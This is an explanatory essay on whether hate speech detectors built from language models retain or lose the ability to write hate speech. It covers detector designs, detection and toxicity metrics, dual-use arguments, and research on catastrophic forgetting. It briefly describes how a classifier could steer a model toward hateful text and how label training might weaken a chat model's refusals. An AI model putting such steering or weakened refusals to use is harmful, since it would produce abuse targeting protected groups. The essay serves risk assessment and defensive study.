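# Hate speech classifiers that are also language models: does skill at detection bring a risk of generation?

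## How one model can be both a hate speech classifier and a language model

Hate speech detection is the automatic labelling of text that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Social media platforms and news sites use it to find comments that break their rules, and chatbot developers use it to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Hate speech has no single agreed definition. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares ten definitions from bodies such as the United Nations and platforms such as Meta and TikTok. They differ in what they count as hate speech, but all of them combine hostile content with a protected target.

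Earlier detectors were built only to label text. Many current ones begin as language models, the kind of software that runs a chatbot, and engineers then train them further to assign labels. So the software that recognises a hateful sentence may also be able to write one. Whether it can depends first on how much of the original language model remains after this conversion, which engineers do in several ways.

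### Predicting the next word

Most current language models do one thing: given some text, they assign a probability to every possible next word. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A deep stack of layers, the body of the network, turns the tokens into a long list of numbers at each position, called a hidden state. The output layer, the last part of the network, then converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, which may hold anything from about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. If s(w) is the score of token w, its probability is

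P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. To write, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the word that came next in a huge collection of text gets a higher probability. Much of that text comes from the web and includes abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, examined two collections of the kind that developers used for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found a significant amount of offensive and otherwise toxic content. A model that learns to continue web text therefore also learns something about how hateful text continues, before anyone uses it as a detector.

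Engineers make a detector by fine-tuning an existing model, called the base model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, here one of texts that people have labelled. This training can change every weight, but with large models engineers more often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices, so that the network computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, the setting Girón and colleagues used, the correction has about 0.4% as many numbers as the original matrix. The original weights stay in the file unchanged unless someone merges the correction into them.

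### Four designs of detector

The oldest design still in common use starts from an encoder. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known encoder, and HateBERT is a version of it with extra training on abusive Reddit comments. An encoder processes a whole text at once, using the words on both sides of each position, and is originally trained to predict masked words. To turn it into a detector, engineers replace the word-prediction layer with a classification layer. The new layer takes the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text, which serves as a summary, and multiplies it by learned weights to produce a score for "hateful". Fine-tuning alters the rest of the encoder somewhat. Even with its word-prediction layer in place, the encoder had no training in continuing a text from left to right.

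The same can be done to a next-word model. Girón and colleagues kept the body of models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral but replaced the language-model output layer with a classification layer, which takes the hidden state of the last token as input. The last token is the natural choice because each position in a next-word model has access only to the text up to that point, so only the final position has access to the whole text. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), a medical study that used the same method, says this "decouples classification from language generation". As shipped, the detector returns label scores and cannot generate text. But its body comes from a model trained to write, and where the engineers used LoRA, all the body's original weights remain, with a correction added to them. Only the language-model output layer is missing, and anyone can download it if the base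 model is public.

Detectors with a classification output layer, on either kind of body, need other software to generate text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, which scores text for hateful content among other categories. When the team had too few examples of rare categories, it used GPT-3, a separate general-purpose model, to generate artificial ones.

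One reason to use a next-word model, even though encoders are far smaller, is that it often handles unfamiliar text better. Girón and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). After training on one dataset, BERT scored 0.87 on new text from that dataset and a Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored 0.91. On four other test sets, BERT's average fell to 0.74 while Mistral's stayed at 0.91. But this advantage is not dependable. After training on a different dataset, the same Mistral model averaged 0.66 on other test sets, slightly below BERT.

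Another design keeps the language-model output layer, and the model writes its label as text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built Meta's guard model this way. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, usually by category. Meta's model writes "safe" or "unsafe", then any categories violated, and the probability of the first word also serves as a score. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, did the same for Danish, training four models to answer a question about each text with a single word, *Ja* or *Nej*. Girón and colleagues used the method without fine-tuning, asking unmodified chat models for a yes or a no. They got AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on a dataset where fine-tuned versions reached about 0.9.

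Here the classifier keeps every part of the original language model. Fine-tuning has only shifted the probabilities, so that the label words are the most likely output after a question of the right form. Nothing in the architecture restricts the model to those words, and in practice it produces others. When Adl Zarabi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned Llama model the question in eleven different ways, only 26% of its outputs on the balanced test contained a verdict that their software could read.

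The newest design adds reasoning. The model takes a written policy and the text to label, writes out how the policy applies to the text, and ends with a verdict. *PAM* (2025) calls such systems policy reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts its own example with traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled cases, so they must be retrained when the policy changes. Reasoning models are slower, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Other developers have followed. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists a guard model from NVIDIA that learned from another model's written reasoning, and one from Alibaba that gives its decision in the first token and adds an explanation only on request. A detector of this kind keeps all the parts of its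 base model and also has to keep some of its writing skill, because its job requires composing connected prose about hateful text.

### Measuring detection

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its labels with those of human annotators. Suppose that 100 comments out of 1,000 are hateful, and that a detector flags 120 comments, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are hateful, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of hateful comments that it flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

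F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. This detector labels 94% of the comments correctly, but a program that never flags anything would manage 90%.

F1 also depends on how common hateful text is in the test set. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. In the example above, its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 0.18, but on a test set that is half hateful, its F1 would be 0.67. One of the encoders that Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested got the highest F1 in its family on balanced data, 0.66, by calling every text offensive, as they point out. Their best fine-tuned model reached 0.84 on balanced data, but when they trained and tested on data with the natural share of offensive comments, about 13%, the best score was 0.62. Real traffic is usually even less balanced, and they cite a measurement that put hateful posts at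 2–3% of a representative day on Twitter. A high F1 score on its own therefore does not establish that a model has a deep grasp of hate speech.

### Measuring what a model writes

Measuring generation is harder because there is no correct answer to compare the output with. The historical starting point is a test Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half, and had language models continue each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, an automatic scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then scored every continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech and covers rude and abusive text of all kinds.

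They computed two figures from these scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, these figures were 0.51 and 0.48 on harmless prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on prompts that were already toxic.

If all prompts were alike and the draws independent, a model with a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would have a 1 − (1 − 0.026)^25 ≈ 0.48 chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. A toxicity probability of 0.48 therefore does not mean that every second sentence is abusive.

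Perspective API also has weaknesses as a measure of hate speech. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, and they object that many of them treat toxicity as if it were hate speech. The two are different. The service has scored harmless sentences as toxic for naming a minority, and it misses hate that relies on implication. A model that writes politely coded hate could therefore score as less toxic than one that swears. Jigsaw also retrained the scoring model without notice. When other researchers rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, so scores from different years are not comparable. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

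Developers now tend to test chat models by sending them requests for forbidden content and having a second language model judge each answer against a policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of answers that do not break the policy. A score of 0.90 means that one answer in ten broke it. OpenAI runs the test on two sets of requests because recent models score close to 1 on the older, simpler set. The newer set consists of long conversations that resemble real use. On the older set, the summary category for hate also includes threatening harassment and extremist propaganda, so this metric, too, covers more than hate speech. Because it measures only whether an answer is unsafe, a refusal passes, and gibberish would too.

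### Writing ability, willingness and added risk

People arguing about dangerous classifiers often confuse three properties that these measurements do not separate. Writing ability is whether a model can produce fluent text of a given kind when made to. Willingness is how often it produces hateful text rather than refusing when asked or prompted, and the term does not imply an inner attitude. Added risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

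Toxicity scores and "not_unsafe" are both closer to measuring willingness than ability. In one experiment, Gehman and colleagues raised the scores of non-toxic words during writing but left GPT-2's weights unchanged. Toxicity probability on harmless prompts dropped from 0.48 to 0.39, although the model had lost no ability. Similarly, in detection, Girón and colleagues found that some chat models refused to answer questions about hateful text, but still had the information needed for a label, which the researchers obtained by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" after the refusal.

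The opposite mistake is also possible. A detector that answers every request with "unsafe" would get a perfect score for not producing hate, even though its weights might still support fluent writing. To find out, a researcher has to rule out refusals and label-printing habits as explanations for the score, get continuous text out of the model, and judge its quality.

Measuring the added risk of releasing a model requires comparing it with what was already available. NVIDIA built one of its guard models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put online. Suppose the guard model wrote hateful text fluently and on request. Releasing it would still add little risk if the Llama model did so equally well, but it would add a good deal if fine-tuning had made hateful text much easier to obtain or much more convincing. A model can therefore have high ability and high willingness to write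 hateful text while adding almost no risk. Most of the disagreement about classifiers is easier to follow once it is clear whether a piece of evidence concerns ability, willingness or added risk.

### Dual use

The general term for this worry is dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it for language technology as the "malicious reuse" of artefacts, including code, data and models, that were made without harmful intent. The harm can fall on any group in society, particularly marginalised groups. The definition excludes unintended side effects, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes, and tools whose main purpose is already harmful. Kaffee and colleagues chose this wording after a survey in which 56% of respondents accepted a shorter draft but a majority found it too vague. The survey had only 48 complete answers, mostly from Europe and North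 America. Of those respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% said they thought about it often or always.

Under this definition, it is dual use when someone makes a published detector write abuse, but not when a model produces abuse after a harmless prompt. The best-known figures from Gehman and colleagues measure the second case.

Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, raises another dual-use worry, arguing that better detection also helps censors. Detectors are known to be biased and to handle context poorly, and the obvious remedy is to make them better at identifying who is speaking and interpreting coded language. But a system that can decipher a coded racist message can also decipher the coded messages of protesters in Iran or dissidents in China, and governments and companies already describe speech they dislike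 as dangerous or hateful. Behrensen considers this a real dilemma, with good reasons both to improve the technology and to tolerate its flaws. The harm in this argument comes from a censor using the labels of a working detector. An encoder that cannot generate text could supply those labels, so removing a detector's ability to write would not solve the problem.

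## Three views on whether a good detector is a dangerous writer

Generating hate speech takes more than the labels a censor would need from a detector, and people who build detectors disagree about whether their software could do it. They usually give the question only a sentence or two in the ethics statement of a technical paper and leave out steps that their conclusion depends on. Filling in those steps gives three arguments. The first is that people can use what a detector has learned about hate speech to generate it. The second is that training on labels turns a model that writes text into one that labels it. The third is that a detector adds nothing to what people could already do with the public model it was built from.

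### Repurposing

In the ethics statement of their Danish study, Adl Zarabi and colleagues grant that the techniques they used to detect offensive comments "could in principle be repurposed to generate such content", or could help people write offensive text that detectors miss. Evading a detector requires only a detector to test against, and the writer could be a person. The worry about generation goes further, because it assumes that recognising hate and writing it draw on the same learning:

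1. To label hate speech accurately, a model must have learned what distinguishes it from other text.
2. A language model can use what it has learned when it writes.
3. A detector fine-tuned from a language model is still a language model, or someone can cheaply make it one again.
4. So someone can make a good detector write hate speech, and the better the detector, the more convincing the result.

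The argument is most persuasive for coded hate. A detector can catch slurs with little more than a word list, but to flag a polite insinuation about an ethnic group, it has to connect the wording with what it implies. Anyone who wants to write deniable abuse has to make the same connection. Detectors that write out their reasoning are even closer to being able to write such abuse.

Some evidence also suggests that training on labels teaches a model something it can reuse. After building Meta's guard model, Inan and colleagues trained it further on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and chatbots, labelled under a different definition of harmful text. The guard model needed only a fifth of this data to do about as well as its base model, Llama 2, did with all of it. Part of this advantage may come from having already learned the output format, since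 Llama 2 without fine-tuning could not produce a well-formed "safe" or "unsafe". The skill that carried over was detection, and the experiment did not test writing.

A detector's labels can teach it only a little about hate. In one balanced version of the Danish experiment, the training set held 680 comments, half of them offensive. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so all the labels together carry at most 680 bits, or 85 bytes, about one line of plain text. The weights could absorb more, because each adjustment also depends on the wording of the comment. But the target was always the single word *Ja* or *Nej*, so training never rewarded a model for producing an offensive comment. Any ability such a detector has to write hateful prose must therefore come mostly from its base model.

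The detection scores support the same conclusion. On comments in their natural proportions, a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 0.23. The best combination of model and question reached 0.45 without fine-tuning and 0.62 with it. Both scores are the best of 44 combinations, each run once, so the exact values mean little. Still, the models could evidently recognise a fair amount of offensive Danish before fine-tuning. This counts against the claim that a better detector is a better writer of hate speech, at least where the improvement comes from a few hundred or a few thousand labels. It doesn't count against the claim that someone can make a detector write hate speech.

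The Danish statement makes a weaker claim. Adl Zarabi and colleagues say people could repurpose "the same techniques", meaning public models and a light fine-tuning procedure. Someone could do that by training the same public models to produce abuse, without using a detector.

Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, warn that people could misuse the detector itself "to generate hate speech targeting specific cultural or demographic groups". Their classifier estimates how likely a person of a given background, described by attributes such as country, religion and sex, is to find a post hateful. It combines learned numbers for each background with a numerical summary of the post and returns a probability, so it cannot generate text. At most, it could help someone pick out the texts from another source that are most hurtful to a chosen group.

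Even that looks doubtful on their own evidence. Cai and Zafarani gave a version of the model a short insulting phrase about women, then the same phrase about men. For the phrase about women, the average score was 0.61 for female readers and 0.58 for male readers. For the phrase about men, it was 0.63 and 0.60. The model predicted more offence among women whichever sex the phrase insulted. Cai and Zafarani suggest that the model may have failed to learn about culture at all, or that women may be more sensitive to such language in general. Under either explanation, the test provides no evidence that an abuser could use the model to find out which wording would hurt which group.

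### Narrowing

It is equally natural to expect the opposite, that a model last trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" will write worse prose than one last trained to write. Ethics statements come close to this claim but don't quite make it, so it is best treated as an inference from how fine-tuning works.

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing this question, though their paper, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, is about separating two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier's predictions. They distinguish trained classifiers, including ones for hate speech, from pre-trained generative models, and say that the classifiers add no misuse risk beyond that of the datasets. But their systems are small prediction layers on top of a frozen encoder and cannot generate text, so the claim does not extend to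 a detector that keeps its language-model output layer.

A looser version of the idea turns up in the survey by Kaffee and colleagues. Asked how they limit misuse of their work, 22.7% of respondents said that they choose tasks they believe are not prone to it. One described these as "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Labelling Danish comments is about as niche as a task gets. Whether a narrow task makes for a narrow model is another matter, and the argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

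1. Fine-tuning makes a model likelier to produce the outputs that training rewards, and less likely to produce others.
2. Training for classification rewards labels and never connected prose.
3. Abilities that further training does not exercise tend to fade, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
4. A general-purpose model has gone through no such narrowing, and its developers have usually trained it to write well.
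5. So a classifier is a weaker writer of hate speech than a general-purpose model of similar size and origin.

Some figures from the Danish experiments by Adl Zarabi and colleagues fit this argument. Their Llama model gave a readable verdict 89% of the time before fine-tuning but only 26% afterwards. Qwen's share fell from 84% to 49%. These drops suggest that fine-tuning weakened the models' ability to follow varied instructions.

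What it has lost is less clear. Mistral's share barely moved, from 89% to 84%, and Gemma's rose from 75% to 90%. When the researchers trained and tested Llama on the full, unbalanced corpus, its share fell only to 71%. The failures also varied, and included empty outputs, endless repetition, echoes of the question and refusals. Repetition would suggest damage to the model's writing, but a refusal would not. A score for well-formed answers does not distinguish between these failures or show whether the model could still continue an ordinary paragraph.

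Adl Zarabi and colleagues believe that fine-tuning changed little. Models trained on a plain question did not always do best on that question, which they explain by saying that light adaptation is "unlikely to alter their ingrained behavioral preferences". This interpretation fits poorly with the drop in Llama's well-formed answers. It does fit the method, though, because if a LoRA correction ships as a separate file, anyone can leave it out and use the original model.

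The premise that training rewards only labels is also false for guard models that learn to explain their verdicts. Inan and colleagues warn that even their guard model, trained to give only labels, "can be prompted with any text to provide a completion".

Even if the narrowing argument is right that a classifier writes less well than a comparable general-purpose model, it is more reassuring about some kinds of hate speech than others. A great deal of online abuse is only a sentence or two long, and a model too damaged to write a good five-paragraph essay might still be able to write an insult. The damage would matter more for propaganda, or for coded hate that has to pass as reasonable comment, because clumsy writing would give it away.

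### No added risk

The remaining argument does not depend on how well a classifier writes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, had more to answer for than most, because they built a system that has eight language models generate hateful text in bulk as training material for detectors. They reply that the models were already public, so "the core generation capability is not introduced" by their work. A detector that generates nothing on purpose can borrow the same defence:

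1. Engineers built the classifier from a base model that anyone can already download.
2. Whatever hate speech the classifier could write, people could get at least as easily from the base model or from another public model.
3. A release adds risk only so far as it lets people do harm that they could not do before.
4. So releasing the classifier adds no risk of generated hate speech.

This is compatible with the repurposing argument, which is about what a detector can do rather than what difference its release makes. Adl Zarabi and colleagues express both views in consecutive sentences. They grant that people could repurpose their techniques, then say that the benefits outweigh the risk, especially for a language as poorly served as Danish, and "especially as the underlying models and methods are already publicly available". They still release their code under a licence that forbids using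 it to generate offensive content. The ban would be unnecessary if public availability settled the matter, so they presumably see it as a strong reason but not a conclusive one.

Other developers have used the same reasoning about data. *ReasoningShield* (2025) introduces a guard model that checks the written reasoning of other models. The paper locates the dual-use risk in the training dataset, whose harmful examples could inform attacks, and responds that similar content is already public in existing safety benchmarks. But a dataset differs from a model in that its harmful examples can be used to train any model, including one far larger than the detector they were collected for.

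Some direct evidence supports the idea that hateful text is easy to get elsewhere. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used existing language models, including OpenAI's, to produce hateful text for training and testing its detectors. This took no sophisticated jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals. The paper nevertheless offers access to its fine-tuned detectors and data only on request. When Inan and colleagues hired outside testers to look for misuse of their guard model, the testers found no risks beyond those of the base model.

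The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "at least as easily", because building a classifier from a language model does not guarantee this. The Danish detectors, for example, are built from chat models, which developers commonly train to refuse hateful requests. If training on labels weakened those refusals, the classifier could be easier to misuse than its base model even if it wrote no better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own system. Packaging public components into one scalable pipeline may add misuse risk, even though every component was already available. People who could assemble such a system themselves often don't, and a finished one saves them the work.

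The argument also fails for a classifier whose base model is private. OpenAI's moderation service, which Inan and colleagues describe as GPT-based, returns only scores, and OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, so outsiders cannot turn the classifier into a generator. But if a company published the weights of a detector built from an unreleased model, it could not defend the release by saying that the base model was already available. It would have to compare the detector with the best models others had already released.

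A further objection is that the argument compares how well the classifier and its base model generate text, while training on labels improves a model's ability to judge text. Someone who already has a model that can write could use a classifier to steer it toward hateful text, by shifting the model's internal activity or word probabilities as it generates. Researchers developed such methods to reduce toxicity, but *DExperts* (2021), a paper on one of them, warned that "any controllable detoxification method runs the risk of dual use", since people could use the same technology to generate hateful text.

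*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) accepts that someone could reverse its method in this way but dismisses the danger because the method applies to pre-trained models that simply continue a text, where such misuse would have no "meaningful malicious utility". The reasoning is presumably that these models already continue toxic text readily enough without help. This argument is reasonable for those models but would be weak for a chat model that normally refuses, because pushing it towards hateful text might produce something that a plain request would not.

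### Where the views conflict

In their cautious forms, all three arguments could be sound. A detector might be able to write hate speech, write it worse than its base model, and add nothing by its release. A conflict appears when people claim more. If better detectors are better writers, then training on labels cannot also make a model a worse one. And if that training removes refusals or produces a judge that helps other models write, then a public base model no longer shows that the classifier is harmless. Whether these stronger claims hold depends on six questions of fact:

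1. **Does the ability to write survive training for classification?** The narrowing argument needs a substantial loss in the writing itself, beyond a new habit of printing labels.
2. **If the ability is lost or hidden, can someone restore it?** Cost matters here. If restoring it takes more work than downloading the base model, few people would have a reason to try.
3. **Does training on labels change willingness?** A classifier that refuses less often than its base model could add risk without writing any better.
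4. **Do recognising and producing hate rest on the same knowledge?** The claim that better detectors are better writers requires this. It also requires that the knowledge a model gains from labels is available to it when it writes.
5. **Does a classifier help another model to generate hate speech?** If it does, even an encoder that cannot write a sentence could add some risk.
6. **What can people already use?** The relevant comparison includes other public models and tools, as well as the base model, and the answer changes as developers release new ones.

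## Whether training for classification removes the ability to write

Training a language model on labels can stop it from writing in practice, sometimes within a few hundred training steps. Models trained this way have answered requests for summaries and translations with only a label, and in one experiment a model ended up producing nonsense. A model that answers with labels may still be able to write if someone finds the right prompt, whereas nonsense suggests that the model has lost the ability. The outcome depends largely on how the model is trained.

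### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. For a detector that writes its label as text, the loss on one example is

loss = −log P(label | text),

where P(label | text) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label word. To reduce the loss, training pushes up the score of that word in proportion to 1 − P(label | text), and pushes down the score of every other word in proportion to that word's own probability. Suppose the model would normally begin its answer to a question about a comment with "This" or "The". Those words start with high probabilities, so training pushes them down hardest. The next example has one of the same few labels as its target, so the push is almost the same again. No example ever rewards a sentence.

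The model computes the scores with the same weights it uses for all other text, so a preference for label words can spread to prompts unrelated to classification. The loss does not penalise this because it covers only classification examples, so a model could lose the ability to write a paragraph without the loss rising.

Some engineers use a milder version. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) describes training in which the output layer can predict only the class words, such as "true" and "false". The loss then compares only those words' scores, so it no longer directly lowers the scores of other words, though it doesn't keep them from changing either.

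With a classification output layer, the loss depends only on the label scores, so training can move the hidden states in any direction that separates hateful text from harmless text. The old language-model output layer learned to predict words from the hidden states as they were before this training, and the loss does not penalize changes that make those predictions worse.

### Labels in place of answers

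Three experiments measured how training for classification affects a model's writing. They used sentence pairs, product reviews and medical text. None used hate speech or measured hateful output, so applying their results to hate speech detectors requires assuming that the effects carry over.

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they tested the model on open trivia questions, each with a worked example in the prompt. After 300 steps, or about eight passes through the 2,490 training examples, 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests for a German translation were also "True" or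 "False".

The model went from answering 17.6% of trivia questions correctly to 0.15%, and its scores for translating and summarising fell to zero. On another test where the right answer was a label, its accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. However, the unmodified mT5 had little writing ability to lose. Its summaries scored 6.4 out of 100 on Rouge-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary.

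To see what the model was learning at each stage, Wang and colleagues also compared the real data with a version whose labels were shuffled at random, which could teach the form of an answer but not which answer was right. At the first step, the two datasets pushed the weights in almost exactly the same direction (a cosine similarity near 1). By step 400, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. So the model first learned to answer "True" or "False" to everything, and only later learned when each answer was correct. A hate speech detector could likewise learn to output labels well before it could detect hate speech well.

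In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a next-word model, the type most current guard models are built from. They trained separate copies of Llama-2-7b on sentiment, paraphrase or inference labels, with two passes over 2,000 examples. They asked each copy to summarise news articles and to write questions, with up to four worked examples in the prompt. Scores on Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference text, were almost zero, and the researchers found that the outputs were mostly labels.

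Copies trained on writing tasks, by contrast, could generally still classify. This difference is partly due to how the models were tested. To score classification, Yang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model got a score even if it would otherwise have written a paragraph. They did not restrict the output in this way on the writing tasks, so a model that tended to print labels failed.

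### Habit or loss

A model can score near zero on Rouge-L because it can no longer summarise, or because it still can but prints a label instead. Yang and colleagues partly separated these explanations. Their prompts for every task had begun with the same symbols, which might have led the models to treat every request as the task they were trained on, so they rewrote the prompts without the shared opening. With no further training, the copy trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries again. It had evidently kept at least some of its ability to summarise, and the old prompt had triggered the labels. It still failed to write questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had lost that ability or needed a different prompt.

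Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, with a training method that stops the habit from forming in the model's own weights. It has two stages:

1. They freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors placed in front of the input where the representations of words would normally go. These vectors absorb the lesson that the answer should be "True" or "False".
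2. They freeze the vectors and fine-tune the model on the same data with the vectors attached. The form of the answer is already right, so most of the remaining error concerns which label is correct, and the weights change mainly to fix that.

Wang and colleagues remove the vectors for any other task. With the vectors, the model labelled 92.8% of sentence pairs correctly, slightly more than the 92.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. Without them, it answered 17.6% of the trivia questions correctly, the same as the original model, and its summaries scored slightly higher than the original's, but its German translation score was about half the original's. When the researchers trained the vectors and the model at the same time, the summary scores fell to zero again, so the benefit came from the order of training rather than the extra vectors.

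Most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from learning the form of the answer, and a model can become a good classifier without that damage. This is only indirect evidence about the model that answered everything with "True" or "False". The two-stage model was never damaged in that way, so its good summaries can't prove that the damaged model could still write them.

Research on factual memory makes it more plausible that a model trained for classification keeps its ability to write. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. To test whether the facts were lost, they briefly retrained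 copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that second half was nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and still 96% for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. The retraining contained none of those answers, so the model must have kept them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation of how so much can disappear at once and yet survive. In their simplified model, a list of numbers called a key represents the subject of each fact:

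k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e.

Here μ is the same for every fact, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. If the answers to the new facts all come from one region of the vocabulary, the errors on those facts push in a common direction. The hidden state h of every old fact then changes at a rate of roughly

dh/dt = −α · δ,

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side is specific to the old fact, so the old hidden states all move together and keep their positions relative to one another. The old answers lose out to the new ones, but the information that distinguishes them is still there. Alongside this shared shift, the model accumulates slower changes that differ from fact to fact, and those cause lasting loss.

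Palit and colleagues tested only facts, so their theory may not apply to labels or prose. If it does, classification training should produce a strong shared shift that hides the model's other abilities, because two label words are about as concentrated as a set of answers can be. One of their findings does not match the mT5 experiment. The hidden facts partly came back as training on the new facts continued, whereas the share of "True" and "False" answers from mT5 levelled off near 100%.

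In this theory, the slow, lasting changes are larger for old material that resembles the new training examples. A hate speech detector's training examples contain a lot of hateful text, so its knowledge of how such text continues might fade faster than its knowledge of, say, recipes. This would support the narrowing argument, but it extrapolates from a model of factual recall.

### When the text turns to nonsense

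The strongest evidence of a loss of writing ability comes from *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a medical classifier that could also explain its predictions. Before building it, they trained a language model through a classification output layer alone, with no objective for writing. As training went on, they prompted the model for answers in a fixed format and counted how many a program could read.

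After the 11th epoch, or pass through the training data, the model produced almost no usable text. The paper includes two samples from the 13th epoch, both made up of repeated syllables and word fragments, some apparently Portuguese, and reports that most other samples were similar. A habit of printing labels can't explain this, because this training never rewarded the model for printing anything, and the model as it stood could no longer form a sentence.

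Yoon and colleagues also compared the label that the model wrote in its text with the one from its classification layer, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement fell from the start of training, long before the text collapsed. They interpret this as a decline in the quality of the text. It is weaker evidence of decline than the nonsense the model later wrote, because training kept changing the classification layer's labels and did nothing to make the written labels match. Agreement could therefore have fallen even if the sentences remained perfectly good.

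It is hard to judge how far the collapse applies to ordinary detectors, because Yoon and colleagues do not clearly report the settings of this run. The paper uses two training sets, one of 1,260 examples and one of 34,759, so 11 epochs could mean about 14,000 training examples or about 380,000, counting repeats. It is also unclear whether they trained all the model's weights or only a small correction added to them. Either way, 11 epochs is a lot. To predict deaths after patients left hospital, they used the version of their final classifier from the fifth epoch.

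If a model produces gibberish after classification training, the body of the network may still retain much of what it learned about language. Training may have changed the hidden states so that the old output layer can no longer turn them into coherent text. The experiment shows that the model lost its working ability to write, but not how much effort it would take to restore it.

### What decides the outcome

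The different training objectives could explain why some models produced labels and another produced nonsense. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues kept the language-model output layer in use, so the hidden states had to remain usable by that layer, at least well enough to produce "True" or "False". Yoon and colleagues' loss did not require this. But they also used a different model and may have trained it for much longer, so the comparison can't show that the objective alone made the difference.

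Training on labels can also leave writing almost unchanged. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 1,050 multiple-choice survey questions. The training scored only the letter of the answer and aimed to match how the public had answered. Jo compared 100 replies to each of eight everyday prompts, including requests for a short story and a joke, before and after training, and found no discernible difference. The model got worse at unrelated multiple-choice questions, so the damage appeared where the prompt resembled the training data in format.

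A second copy, which Jo trained on short answers from a television quiz, did worse. It broke off about one story in three before the end and consistently told jokes without the punchline. Jo suggests that the model gave shorter replies because it had learned to end its output early. Training on short prose answers apparently harmed open-ended writing more than training on single letters did, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple version of the narrowing argument. Jo judged the replies by reading them and tested only one small model, so this is a counterexample and not a general rule.

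Jo's model may have kept writing partly because its training was gentler. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was at most 0.0001, compared with 0.002 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Jo also kept the version that did best on held-out questions. Another possible reason is that the everyday prompts looked nothing like a survey question, while Yang and colleagues' first set of prompts closely resembled their training data. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

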